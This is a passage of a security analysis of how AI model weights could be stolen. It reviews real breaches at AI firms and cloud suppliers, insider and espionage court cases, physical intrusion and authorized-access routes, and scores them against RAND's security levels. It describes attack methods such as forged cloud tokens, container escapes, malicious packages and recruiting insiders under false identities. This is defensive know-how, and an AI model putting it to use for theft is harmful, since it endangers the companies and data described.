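| Point on the path | What the intruder gains | Cases that reached it | What could stop the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device or account | Open sessions and saved keys | OpenAI, May | Isolating the device and revoking its credentials |
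| Code and business systems | Source code, plans and often more credentials | OpenAI, May and June; Anthropic, October | Separate logins and approvals for production systems |
| Production or development machines | The ability to run programs near models and data | Hugging Face, July; Fireworks, October | Keeping weights on a few restricted systems |
| Weight storage | The files, possibly encrypted | None known among these cases | Storing the decryption keys elsewhere |
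| A machine outside the company | A copy the thief can run | None known among these cases | Limits on outgoing data |

At the two leading developers, the intruders reached code or business systems but went no further. This is only weak evidence that the later defenses work. Hacktron's researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI, and Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, whereas real thieves would have kept going. Among these intruders, only the May attackers were criminals, and OpenAI found no sign that they used what they took.

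An intruder might also skip directly from the second row to the fourth if a code repository contained the key to a service account that can read the weights. Searching repositories for such keys is therefore one of the cheapest ways to protect the weights.

### Known successes, unknown attempts

These records show that credential attacks work against AI companies, including two of the richest. But the records mostly leave out failed attempts, so a known breach could be the result of ten attempts or ten thousand, and the records can't be used to confirm RAND's scores.

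Breaches are hard to count because two headlines may describe the same theft. In September 2026 the French developer Mistral denied that hackers had breached it again. According to Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, the code then on sale looked much like code that had leaked in May.

Other breaches are counted late or not at all. RAND notes that most hacking campaigns by advanced groups, such as state-backed ones, last for years before anyone discovers them. If a state hacked an AI company in 2025, the breach might therefore still be missing from the public record. The reliability of a company's statement that it found "no evidence" of further access depends on how complete its logs are and how long it has kept them.

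Both companies also have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools, so an alarming result helps its business, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum.

Their dispute did reveal a failed attempt, which breach records usually lack. Cathedral said its agents found a way in within 12 hours, but Anthropic said the startup had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Companies that hire outside testers could collect such failures systematically and publish them, so that the experts could check their scores against them.

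## Incident records: cloud providers and other suppliers

Some of the credentials that AI companies lost in 2026 leaked through a supplier. A breach at one supplier can spread to many customers, who usually can't see or fix the fault themselves. The suppliers closest to model weights are the cloud providers that store and run them, followed by the makers of the software and chips that process them.

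### Who can reach weights on rented machines

A cloud provider owns the building, the servers and the software that manages them. The developer keeps its weights in the provider's storage and copies them into the memory of graphics chips to run the model. Encryption protects the weights in storage and during transfer, but an ordinary chip can only calculate with unencrypted weights. Several parts of the service could therefore expose them.

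| Part of the service | What it does | How it could expose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Creates, copies, moves and deletes customers' machines and disks | Whoever controls it might copy a disk or a running machine's memory |
| Provider's staff | Maintain the hardware and the control plane | An administrator might misuse high privileges or lose them to an attacker |
| Identity service | Issues and checks the tokens that prove who a user or program is | An attacker with a forged token could read files as if they were the developer |
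| Other tenants | Run their own programs on the same hardware | A flaw in the barrier between customers might let one read another's data |

A provider may also have a contractual right to some access, which is a separate question from theft.

For a small company, renting cloud servers is usually safer than running its own, and RAND allows a standard cloud provider at its two lowest security levels, SL1 and SL2. At SL3, the cloud network must be reserved for sensitive data, as in Amazon's GovCloud, and the machines that hold weights can't be shared with other organizations. At SL4, the developer's hardware must be in at least a separate room, and RAND suspects that no standard cloud service can provide the required isolation.

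### A target with no entry of its own

None of the 38 attack vectors is specific to cloud providers. The risks from these providers fall mainly under the four vectors below, which also cover many other suppliers. The scores come from Nevo and colleagues.

| Entry | Example that RAND gives | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defenses start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment | Storm-0558, ChaosDB, SolarWinds, Okta | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
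| Vendors with access to information | A subcontractor's stolen credential, used to breach the US Office of Personnel Management | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | Forged cloud tokens in the SolarWinds breach | 2 | 3 | 3 | SL3 |
| Secret material that undermines a protocol | Break-ins at companies that vouch for websites' identities | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL3 |

The estimated chance of success depends heavily on which entry an incident is listed under. In the Storm-0558 case, attackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read customers' email. RAND lists the case under services and equipment, where it gives a standard state operation a more than 80 percent chance of success. The case also fits RAND's definition of secret material, which covers keys that don't belong to the victim, and there the same kind of operation has a 20 to 40 percent chance. Neither figure is an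 estimate of the chance of reaching weights through a cloud provider, because "services and equipment" also includes printers and air conditioning.

Listing the risks separately also hides how many protections can fail at once. A developer might use one provider for its weights, decryption keys, logins and access logs. An attacker who controls that provider's identity service might get past all of these protections. SL3 requires independent layers of security, and two layers that rely on the same identity service aren't independent.

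The provider's employees are also easy to overlook. RAND calls for background checks on all of a developer's staff at SL3, but covers a supplier's staff only through a general rule that suppliers must be as secure as the developer. A customer would struggle to verify that a large cloud company meets that rule.

Leaving the provider out is reasonable because most entries describe methods, and an attacker could use phishing, bribery or a zero-day against a provider as well as against a developer, so a separate entry would repeat much of the list. But the list already makes exceptions for important targets, such as access control systems, and a provider that holds the weights seems at least as important. The 2026 list by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues has four supply-chain entries, including a new one for front operations and ruses, but still none for cloud providers.

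### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people and 22 organizations. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major cyber incidents. The board describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage.

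Storm-0558 entered email accounts using session tokens it had forged. Microsoft signs the session tokens it issues with a secret key, and its email service accepts tokens with a valid signature. The group had obtained a signing key from 2016, so it could make its own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had delayed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts as well. The group could therefore enter essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It never had to log in, so it didn't need passwords, and hardware security keys would not have stopped it.

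The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. On June 15, its security staff noticed unusual access to its email. The next day they received alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which analyzed a log of mailbox access. The rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft. They could see the log only because the department had paid for a premium license. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers offer a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge.

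Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In six weeks, a connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer a two-terabyte model more than 20 times. RAND requires a log of access to the weights from SL1 onward, but a developer that rents its storage can check only the events its provider records and shares.

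Nobody knows which attack vector the group used to get the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer that could break its encryption and an insider who stole the key when it was created, but by the time of the board's report it still didn't know how or when the theft happened. Microsoft had published a likely cause in September 2023 and admitted to the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. Customers couldn't investigate the theft themselves, so for six months they had to judge their own risk using a wrong explanation.

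The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked, so the case is better evidence about Microsoft in 2023 than about cloud providers in general today. It also involved email, and a key that gives access to mailboxes doesn't necessarily give access to the storage where a developer keeps its weights.

Storm-0558's history is a reason not to dismiss routes with low scores. According to the board, the security industry links the group to the 2009 attacks on Google and over two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys behind RSA's SecurID login devices. A single operation to steal a master key may well have only a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, but this group seems to have been trying for more than a decade.

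### SolarWinds and Okta

In the SolarWinds breach, attackers also forged Microsoft cloud tokens, but they did so from inside the cloud customers' own networks. They got in by tampering with an update to SolarWinds' network management software that those customers installed, then used the forged tokens to reach the customers' cloud resources. A developer could therefore lose control of its cloud account because of an ordinary office program, even if its cloud provider had made no mistake.

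The victims included the Pentagon and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. RAND notes that Microsoft, Intel and Cisco were also affected, and that many AI organizations depend on them for important hardware and software.

Okta sells login services to other companies. In 2022 the group Lapsus$ got into Okta through an outside vendor that had access to its systems. By RAND's count, this opened a way into 366 companies, though the count doesn't measure how much the group took from each. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024) reports that Lapsus$ often used its access to one victim to get into others.

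The Lapsus$ breach of Okta shows that compromising an identity supplier doesn't require a state's resources. It supports the score of 4 that OC3 attackers get for services and equipment. The breach began through a vendor with access to information, so it fits less well with their score of 2 in that category. But a score of 2 means an estimated 20 to 40 percent chance of success, which one successful attack can't refute.

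An attack like this could also weaken a defense that RAND relies on at SL3, the rule that at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. If one login supplier verifies both people's identities, an attacker who controls that supplier might be able to impersonate both. A developer could prevent this by having approvers sign with hardware keys that the developer has registered itself.

### Flaws between customers

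ChaosDB was a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud that let a remote attacker take over other customers' accounts. RAND lists it among attacks, but its source is a report by Wiz, the cloud security company whose researchers found the flaw. The flaw shows that the barrier between customers of a major provider can fail, but not that thieves have exploited such a failure.

Services that run AI models for customers may be especially prone to such flaws. Wiz's *SAPwned* explains that these services let customers run their own models and applications, which amounts to letting them run any code they like. Anyone can sign up as a customer, so an attacker can start from inside the service without breaking in. Wiz's researchers found flaws that let them take over SAP AI Core, a service for building and running AI applications, and reach customers' data.

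In a year-long project, Wiz researchers tested the security of SAP AI Core, Hugging Face and the model-hosting company Replicate. *Isolation or Hallucination* (2024), Wiz's announcement of a talk, notes that thousands of customers entrust private models and datasets to such services. The researchers got into confidential data and models across the platforms, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The intruders in the credential cases are not known to have gone this far. Because this was a security test, it doesn't count as a theft, but a criminal with the same access could have copied private models.

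A later project tested one flaw against many providers. Providers often separate customers with containers, which package each program with the files it needs but share the host machine's operating system. The flaw was in NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA's graphics chips, and it let a malicious container break out and reach the host machine. Black Hat's *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025) calls the toolkit a single point of failure because the overwhelming majority of AI applications run on NVIDIA's products.

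The researchers used the flaw to compromise more than 10 cloud providers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, compared three of them:

| Service | What the researchers could reach |
|---|---|
| Azure Container Instances | No other customer's data |
| Replicate | Limited data, and the company detected the activity |
| DigitalOcean's Paperspace | All customers' models, secrets and source code |

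The same flaw led to very different results, depending on what other barriers stood behind the container. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, advise providers not to use containers as the only barrier and to add virtual machines, which give each customer a separate operating system. They chose the three services to illustrate a range of outcomes, so the table doesn't show how common each outcome is.

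NVIDIA fixed the flaw, and the researchers worked with Replicate and DigitalOcean to resolve the problems. But the researchers end their slides by announcing a second vulnerability, CVE-2025-23266, as their next subject. A developer that rents whole machines, as SL3 requires, doesn't share them with other customers who could exploit flaws like these, but it does still share the provider's control plane and identity service.

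Attackers have also used a cloud provider to reach an AI host, as in the second Fireworks breach. A company that pays Fireworks to run a private model may not have chosen that provider and may not know its name.

### Outside code near the weights

Developers build AI systems largely from other people's code. RAND cites a finding that 48 percent of open-source codebases contain at least one known high-risk vulnerability. Each outside component usually relies on other components, so a company may run code from thousands of people it has never dealt with.

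An attacker can tamper with a component that other software depends on. In the PyTorch case, the attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python code, under the same name as torchtriton, a component that PyTorch needed. Users' computers installed the malicious package in place of the real one.

The backdoor in xz could have had wider effects. A malicious version of this data compression tool put a backdoor in SSH, the program administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. Andres Freund, a software engineer, reported the backdoor on a public mailing list in March 2024. A backdoor in SSH can give an attacker control of a server without a stolen password, and many of the servers that train and run AI models use Linux.

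According to RAND, attackers exploited vulnerabilities in Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many machines. RAND classifies the attacks as deliberate compromise of the AI supply chain, but the attackers didn't have to tamper with Ray, so the case belongs with existing flaws in AI software. A developer's best defenses against such flaws are to fix the settings and keep the system off the public internet. The case is still one of the most relevant to weight theft because the attackers were also able to compromise models.

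The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and TanStack hit software farther from the weights, and neither is known to have given attackers access to any weights. The danger depends heavily on where the compromised code runs. A compromised web development tool on an engineer's laptop can expose credentials, while a malicious component in a training framework may already be on a machine that has the weights in memory.

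The Mercor breach went through two suppliers, since AI companies used Mercor and Mercor used LiteLLM. A developer that carefully reviewed Mercor's security might never have looked at LiteLLM's. At SL4, RAND requires software to meet SLSA, a standard that provides evidence of how a program was built. RAND warns that SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies, so the developer has to check the whole dependency tree separately. SLSA also can't show that the source code is free of backdoors. If a project's maintainers accept one, the finished program can still have a valid build record.

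RAND's stricter option at SL4 is to run only applications that have passed a thorough security review. RAND thinks popular machine learning platforms would probably fail this review because they have so many dependencies. A developer would have to spend heavily on securing them or write its own replacements.

Supply-chain attacks also complicate the advice to update software quickly. At SL3, companies must install critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems. Quick updates fix known flaws, but a company that installs every new release immediately will be among the first to install a malicious one. One compromise is to rush urgent security fixes and delay other releases until more people have examined them. A short delay won't always be enough. In 2018, attackers hid cryptocurrency-stealing code in a popular JavaScript package, and users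 downloaded it 8 million times in the nearly two months before anyone noticed.

The recent cases cast doubt on the 2024 score of 1 for amateurs. Participants in the exercise by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought anyone could attempt such attacks, because so much AI development depends on open-source code.

### Chips and firmware

Hardware is harder to tamper with. The same participants thought such tampering was much less feasible for amateurs and lone professionals, who usually lack physical access, relationships with manufacturers or the ability to sustain a long operation.

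The public evidence is also weaker. RAND cites what it calls allegations that Chinese attacks on computer hardware gave access to servers at top American companies. Its firmer examples are mostly accidental flaws. Vulnerabilities in firmware, the basic software built into a device, put millions of data center servers at risk, and one flaw in Intel chips went unfixed for seven years. The weakened cipher machines of Operation Rubicon show that a state can corrupt equipment at its source, but they are not evidence that any state has done this to AI chips.

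A developer has few ways to check a supplier's hardware. SL4 requires an audit of the source code for all hardware, and RAND names network cards and graphics chips, which carry and process the weights, as particularly large gaps. At SL5, hardware must come from the developer or from an extremely reliable source. Few companies could make their own AI chips, so most would have to trust a manufacturer.

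### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing is meant to let a developer use a provider's machines without trusting the provider to keep its data secret. The chip sets up a protected area and encrypts its memory. Programs inside the area can read the data, but the control plane, the provider's administrators and other customers can access it only in encrypted form. Before any secrets go in, a check called attestation takes place. The chip produces a signed statement of which code is running in the area, and the developer can refuse to release the weights unless that code matches the version it approved.

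The technique would help against several of the attacks above. An intruder who escaped from a container could reach the host but couldn't read the protected memory. Someone who forged a token and downloaded the stored weights would have an encrypted file without the key to decrypt it.

The protection depends on how a developer sets it up. RAND requires that the key encrypting the weights be generated inside the protected area and never leave it. The area must run only signed code that the developer has specified and audited in advance, and that code must output nothing except the model's responses. If the code could output the weights or the key, an attacker could obtain them without breaking the encryption.

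Attestation can't detect malicious code that the developer has already approved. If a component like the fake torchtriton passed the audit, the chip would correctly report that it was running the approved software, and the malicious component would be inside the protected environment with the weights. The rule about outputs might still stop it from sending them anywhere. Confidential computing therefore reduces the risk from the provider, but securing the software supply chain remains as important as before.

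Customers can still try to copy a model through its answers, and a provider can still delete the files or switch off the machines. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because attestation depends on the manufacturer's design and signing keys. In 2024, RAND noted that confidential computing on graphics chips lacked protection against physical attacks, which a provider's staff are well placed to attempt.

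RAND's conditions also cover only a model that is answering requests. Researchers who train or study a model need to change its weights and run new code on them, which is hard to do when only a short list of approved programs can run. A developer could protect the model it sells and still have readable copies of the weights on its research machines.

Confidential computing first appears in the benchmarks at SL4, and only "when available". SL3 forbids any third-party service from accessing the weights, but it has no equivalent measure to keep a cloud provider from reading them in memory. A developer at SL3 must therefore run its own machines or rely on the provider's internal controls.

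In mid-2024, RAND judged that the technique wasn't yet ready for everyday use, and it still needed work in 2026. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it the fourth most important area for work on AI security. A tamper-resistant hardware module designed specifically to hold model weights ranked eighth.

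## Court and espionage records: recruited insiders and physical entry

Encryption can keep weights secret from a cloud provider, but some of the developer's own staff still have to work with them. An attacker can recruit one of those employees, get an agent hired, or enter the building. Court and espionage records show people using all of these methods to obtain other secrets, though none of the cases below is known to have involved the weights of a leading model.

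### How recruiters get employees to help

RAND's entry for bribes and cooperation covers paying an employee, asking for a favor, and working with someone who already has a grudge or a cause. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it purely for money, although people who knew him suggested other motives. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, because she opposed US policy toward Central America, and she spied for well over a decade. Some employees don't realize they are taking a bribe. A recruiter might offer an engineer a fee to try out a new product.

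Recruiters who use extortion threaten the employee or the employee's family instead of offering a reward. Russia allegedly forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their relatives. Recruiters can also create leverage by asking for something that seems trivial, such as a copy of one file. They then reveal how serious it was and threaten to report the employee who refuses to continue.

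In candidate placement, a state trains an agent who then applies for a job. Many employers look for similar qualifications, so the state can use agents it trained long before it chose a target. RAND's examples include Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, and a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. The Motorola example is weak, because the accusation doesn't show that anyone planted her in the job. (The two remaining human intelligence entries, investor leverage and access approved by a company's leaders, work through the organization itself.)

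RAND argues that recruiting an insider is easier and safer than most people assume, because recruiters can pretend to be anyone and invent a goal that suits the employee's beliefs. An engineer who thinks the company is too secretive might hear from a supposed transparency campaigner, and one who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear about a plan to slow it down. A loyal employee is less likely to refuse this than the approach most people imagine, in which a foreign agent asks them to betray the company, and an employee who reports it can describe only a false identity.

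This is convincing for small favors, such as running a program or describing how a network is set up, but less so for copying the weights, which an engineer would know was serious no matter who asked. Montes's case supports the point about beliefs, but none of RAND's examples of bribery describes a recruiter who hid behind a false identity.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The fullest court record of an insider stealing AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's systems, and prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal Google Cloud account (Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* summarizes the court records). The material included hardware blueprints and the software platforms Google uses to train large language models,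 according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. It would have helped someone build models, but it didn't include a finished model.

Ding wanted the documents for a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that they didn't have to show that the government had sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

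The Justice Department said Ding had applied to a talent program, claiming that his company's product would help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. Chhabria nevertheless overturned the espionage convictions in August. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give the secrets to officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the Chinese government.

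The theft convictions stood. In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

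Prosecutors didn't prove that anyone had sent Ding, so his case is evidence about insiders rather than about bribery, extortion or placement. RAND's list has no entry for an employee who steals on their own initiative, because it treats insiders as a class of attacker rather than a method of attack. The case is also weak evidence about whether Google would have missed a theft of weights. A few thousand pages are far smaller than a multi-terabyte file, so a limit on outgoing data that would stop a weight thief might never have affected Ding.

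### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device plugged into the back of a television and concealed in toilet paper about two days after it was installed, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

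The FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant a recording device, and that the couple and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). A court kept him in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). These are allegations, and the charge of intercepting conversations doesn't require proof that he worked for a foreign state. A recorder in a meeting room couldn't have captured model weights, but it might have revealed who had access to them.

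Prosecutors have also charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that they transferred confidential data to unauthorized places, including Iran.

Companies have brought civil suits over staff who left for competitors. In September 2025, a judge ordered a former xAI engineer to hand over his devices for forensic examination in a suit accusing him of stealing trade secrets before he joined OpenAI (Konnath, 2025). In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI over hardware secrets, alleging that OpenAI's chief hardware officer had told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to job interviews (The Next Web, 2026). If that is true, the interviews served the purpose of a bribe, because employees had a reason to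 impress a possible employer.

### Thieves who never reach court

Court records cover only thefts that somebody noticed, reported and chose to pursue. They probably overrepresent careless thieves, such as employees who upload files to accounts in their own names. A trained agent would leave less evidence, and a government that caught one might watch or expel the agent rather than reveal its own methods at a trial.

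The records also reflect prosecutors' priorities. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have charged Ding if the case had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The number of China-linked cases is therefore a poor measure of China's share of the thefts.

States themselves are hard to convict. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and gave up the right to bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. So the lack of convictions for state-run thefts from AI companies is weak evidence that no such thefts have happened.

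At a minimum, the cases show that an employee of a leading AI company took valuable secrets over 11 months with no known outside help, and that the FBI arrested him almost two years after he started. They don't show how often recruiters succeed, and none of them involves extortion. The stolen material included no weights, which is only mildly reassuring because far more employees can open design documents than can copy weights.

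### Operatives in remote jobs

Remote work has made it easier to place insiders in companies. North Korea has placed IT workers at American companies under false or stolen identities, often with helpers in the United States who keep the company laptops running at home so the workers appear to be local. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that got such workers jobs at more than 300 companies. Most of the workers aim to earn salaries for the regime, but some have stolen data and demanded money for it.

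RAND describes placement as costly and less opportunistic than other kinds of recruitment. The North Korean scheme suggests that a state can also apply for many jobs at once and accept that some applicants will fail. But a remote programming job at an ordinary company is very different from one with access to model weights, and a leading AI developer presumably vets people more carefully before giving them that access. The background checks RAND requires at SL3 might expose a false identity, but they would be less effective against an agent with a real name and a clean record. SL4 is meant to address that harder problem.

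### Why bribery becomes feasible at OC3

Bribery and extortion both rise from a score of 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, while placement stays at 1 until OC4. Bribery's score rises partly because OC3 attackers have more money. An OC2 attacker's $10,000 may not tempt a well-paid AI engineer, but a criminal syndicate at OC3 can spend up to $1 million.

The score for extortion is harder to explain. RAND gives amateurs the lowest score, although it notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. It doesn't give its reasons. The experts may have thought that a lone hacker would be unwilling to make such a threat, or that a frightened employee would call the police instead of helping. Either would lower the score, which covers willingness as well as ability.

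The jump at OC3 could also come from insiders, who are in the same class as syndicates. A senior researcher may be able to persuade a colleague to share access without paying anything. Each score represents whichever actor in the class is best at the attack, so readers can't tell whether the 4 for bribery refers to a wealthy syndicate or a trusted coworker.

RAND put crime syndicates and insiders in the same class, OC3, because defending against either costs about the same. Many measures also work against both. If no single employee can copy the weights, a syndicate gains less by bribing one or stealing that person's login. But Ding's theft shows that the shared class can be misleading. He didn't need ten professionals or a large budget, so his operation was close to OC1 in cost, and only his access put him in OC3. A startup might reasonably decide that no crime syndicate is interested in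 it yet, but its employees already pose an insider risk.

A separate security level for insiders would be awkward, because they are stronger than syndicates in some ways and weaker in others. It would be better to keep one level and publish separate OC3 scores for the two groups. Insiders can also exceed OC3, because an employee recruited by a major intelligence service has both an insider's access and a state's resources. SL5 therefore requires supervision of everyone who enters the area where the weights are kept. It is also the first level that protects executives and staff who handle sensitive material, although under RAND's own rule, defenses against extortion should start at SL3.

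### From a planted USB stick to an army

The table lists the seven physical vectors roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The middle column gives the weakest attacker class with a score above 1.

| Vector | Feasible from | Example in RAND's report |
|---|---|---|
| Planted portable devices | OC1 | A USB device found in a parking lot on a Middle Eastern base led to the infection of US Defense Department computers in 2008 |
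| Direct physical access | OC3 | Attackers posing as night janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui's London bank |
| Devices in other locations | OC3 | Someone reportedly copied a US commerce secretary's laptop during a 2007 trip to China |
| Evading physical access controls | OC4 | Activist hackers got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras |
| Penetrating hardware security | OC4 | Techniques for getting data out of protected chips |
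| Armed break-in | OC4 | Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data center and took servers |
| Military takeover | OC5 | Soldiers entered data centers across Myanmar during the 2021 coup |

The cheapest attacks need little equipment. An $80 USB device can type commands into a computer as if it were a keyboard. RAND points out that if a building is easy to enter, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to do so at almost no risk to itself.

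The Sumitomo attackers were trying to steal hundreds of millions of pounds, but their method would also suit someone stealing model weights. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive, but a hidden recorder can capture the password when an employee next types it. A visitor who reaches an unencrypted copy can carry it out on a pocket-sized drive that holds several terabytes, avoiding any limit on network traffic.

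Two of the examples fit poorly with the scores. Evading access controls and armed break-ins both score 1 for OC3, yet the Verkada intruders were activists, and the Chicago robbers, who carried out the fourth break-in at that facility in two years, look like ordinary criminals. One explanation for the low scores is that neither group came close to stealing protected data. The activists didn't use the cameras to enter a building, and the robbers took equipment worth thousands of dollars, apparently to resell it. They couldn't have read encrypted drives without the keys. Still, the cases show that groups other than states can get past cameras and guards, so a score of 2 for syndicates would be easier to defend.

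The example for military takeover, by contrast, makes the attack look easier than it would be against a foreign company, because the Myanmar army was acting inside its own country and faced no foreign retaliation for entering the buildings.

### The dispute over costly physical measures

At SL3, a developer must keep its data centers guarded or locked and regularly search them for intruders and unauthorized devices. SL4 bans other devices near the weights and adds protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on leaked signals. SL5 adds rigorous equipment inspections and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets.

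The experts consulted for RAND's 2024 report disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND didn't say which professions took which side. Among the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for their later report, it was mainly intelligence veterans who supported shielding rooms against leaked signals and commercial cybersecurity specialists who doubted it.

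Court records help justify the cheaper measures. Cameras gave investigators a suspect in the OpenAI case, and a search for unauthorized devices could find a recorder like the one in that case. Guards and device bans also work against insiders and thieves, so a company can justify them without believing in exotic state methods.

None of these cases provides evidence about shielding. To prosecute someone for collecting signals, the authorities would have to catch them and then describe the method in public, which an intelligence agency would usually want to avoid. The intelligence veterans could therefore be right even though no court record supports them, but companies have only their word to rely on.

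The decision is harder because a company can hire guards or ban phones within weeks but can't easily shield a finished data center. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the top two levels to plan now for measures with long lead times, including buildings and staff vetting. For a developer that isn't convinced, a sensible compromise is to design new sites so that shielding can be added later, and to spend first on guards, searches and limits on who can copy the weights.

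## Contracts, laws and government orders: access that is authorized

Guards, searches and copying limits protect a company's weights only if the company wants to keep outsiders away from them. Sometimes its leaders agree to give an outsider access, or an investor, a buyer or a government pressures them to. RAND's list has two entries for such access, and there is little public evidence for either.

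### Leverage and approved access

An organizational leverage attack works through financial or legal pressure. An investment or grant may look innocent until the funder starts making demands. The organization may not notice the attack. In RAND's example, an investor promotes a collaboration with another institution, which then gets legitimate access because the organization uses its software.

In organizationally approved access, some or all of the organization's leaders knowingly cooperate, perhaps for payment.

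| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defenses start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |

RAND gives both vectors the top score for OC5 but offers only one example of each. For leverage, it cites the US Justice Department's accusation that the Chinese company Huawei used its legitimate business with American companies to steal trade secrets. That accusation involves business partners rather than an investor forcing a company to give it access. For approved access, RAND cites the FBI's Carnivore wiretap, which is a case of legal compulsion, because a court can authorize a wiretap without the consent of a company's leaders. The scores therefore rest almost entirely on the judgement of experts, whose opinions varied widely in this category.

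A better precedent is Crypto AG, which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought. The purchase gave them classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. Intelligence services are evidently willing to buy a technology company secretly, but they bought this one to spy on its customers, not to take a secret the company held.

RAND's attacker budgets are also a poor guide to these vectors. A hacking operation spends its budget, but an investor gets shares in return and may later sell them at a profit. A state-backed fund could invest $100 million in an AI developer, ten times the OC4 budget, without losing any of it.

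### Querying, hosting and possession

"Access to a model" can mean three things, and they carry very different risks.

| Form of access | What the holder can do | How the developer can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to query | Send requests and read the answers, within the developer's limits | Close the account |
| Hosted copy | Store the weights and run the model for the developer | Move the model elsewhere and have the host delete its copy |
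| Possession | Run, change and copy the model at will | Go to court, with no certainty that every copy is gone |

Companies tend to announce deals in vague terms, such as "technology" or "intellectual property". A license is a legal permission, and a company can hold one without receiving the weights file. A cloud provider often has the file on its servers but no right to use it for its own purposes.

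### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and has a license to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" through 2032, though the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also keeps a 27 percent stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

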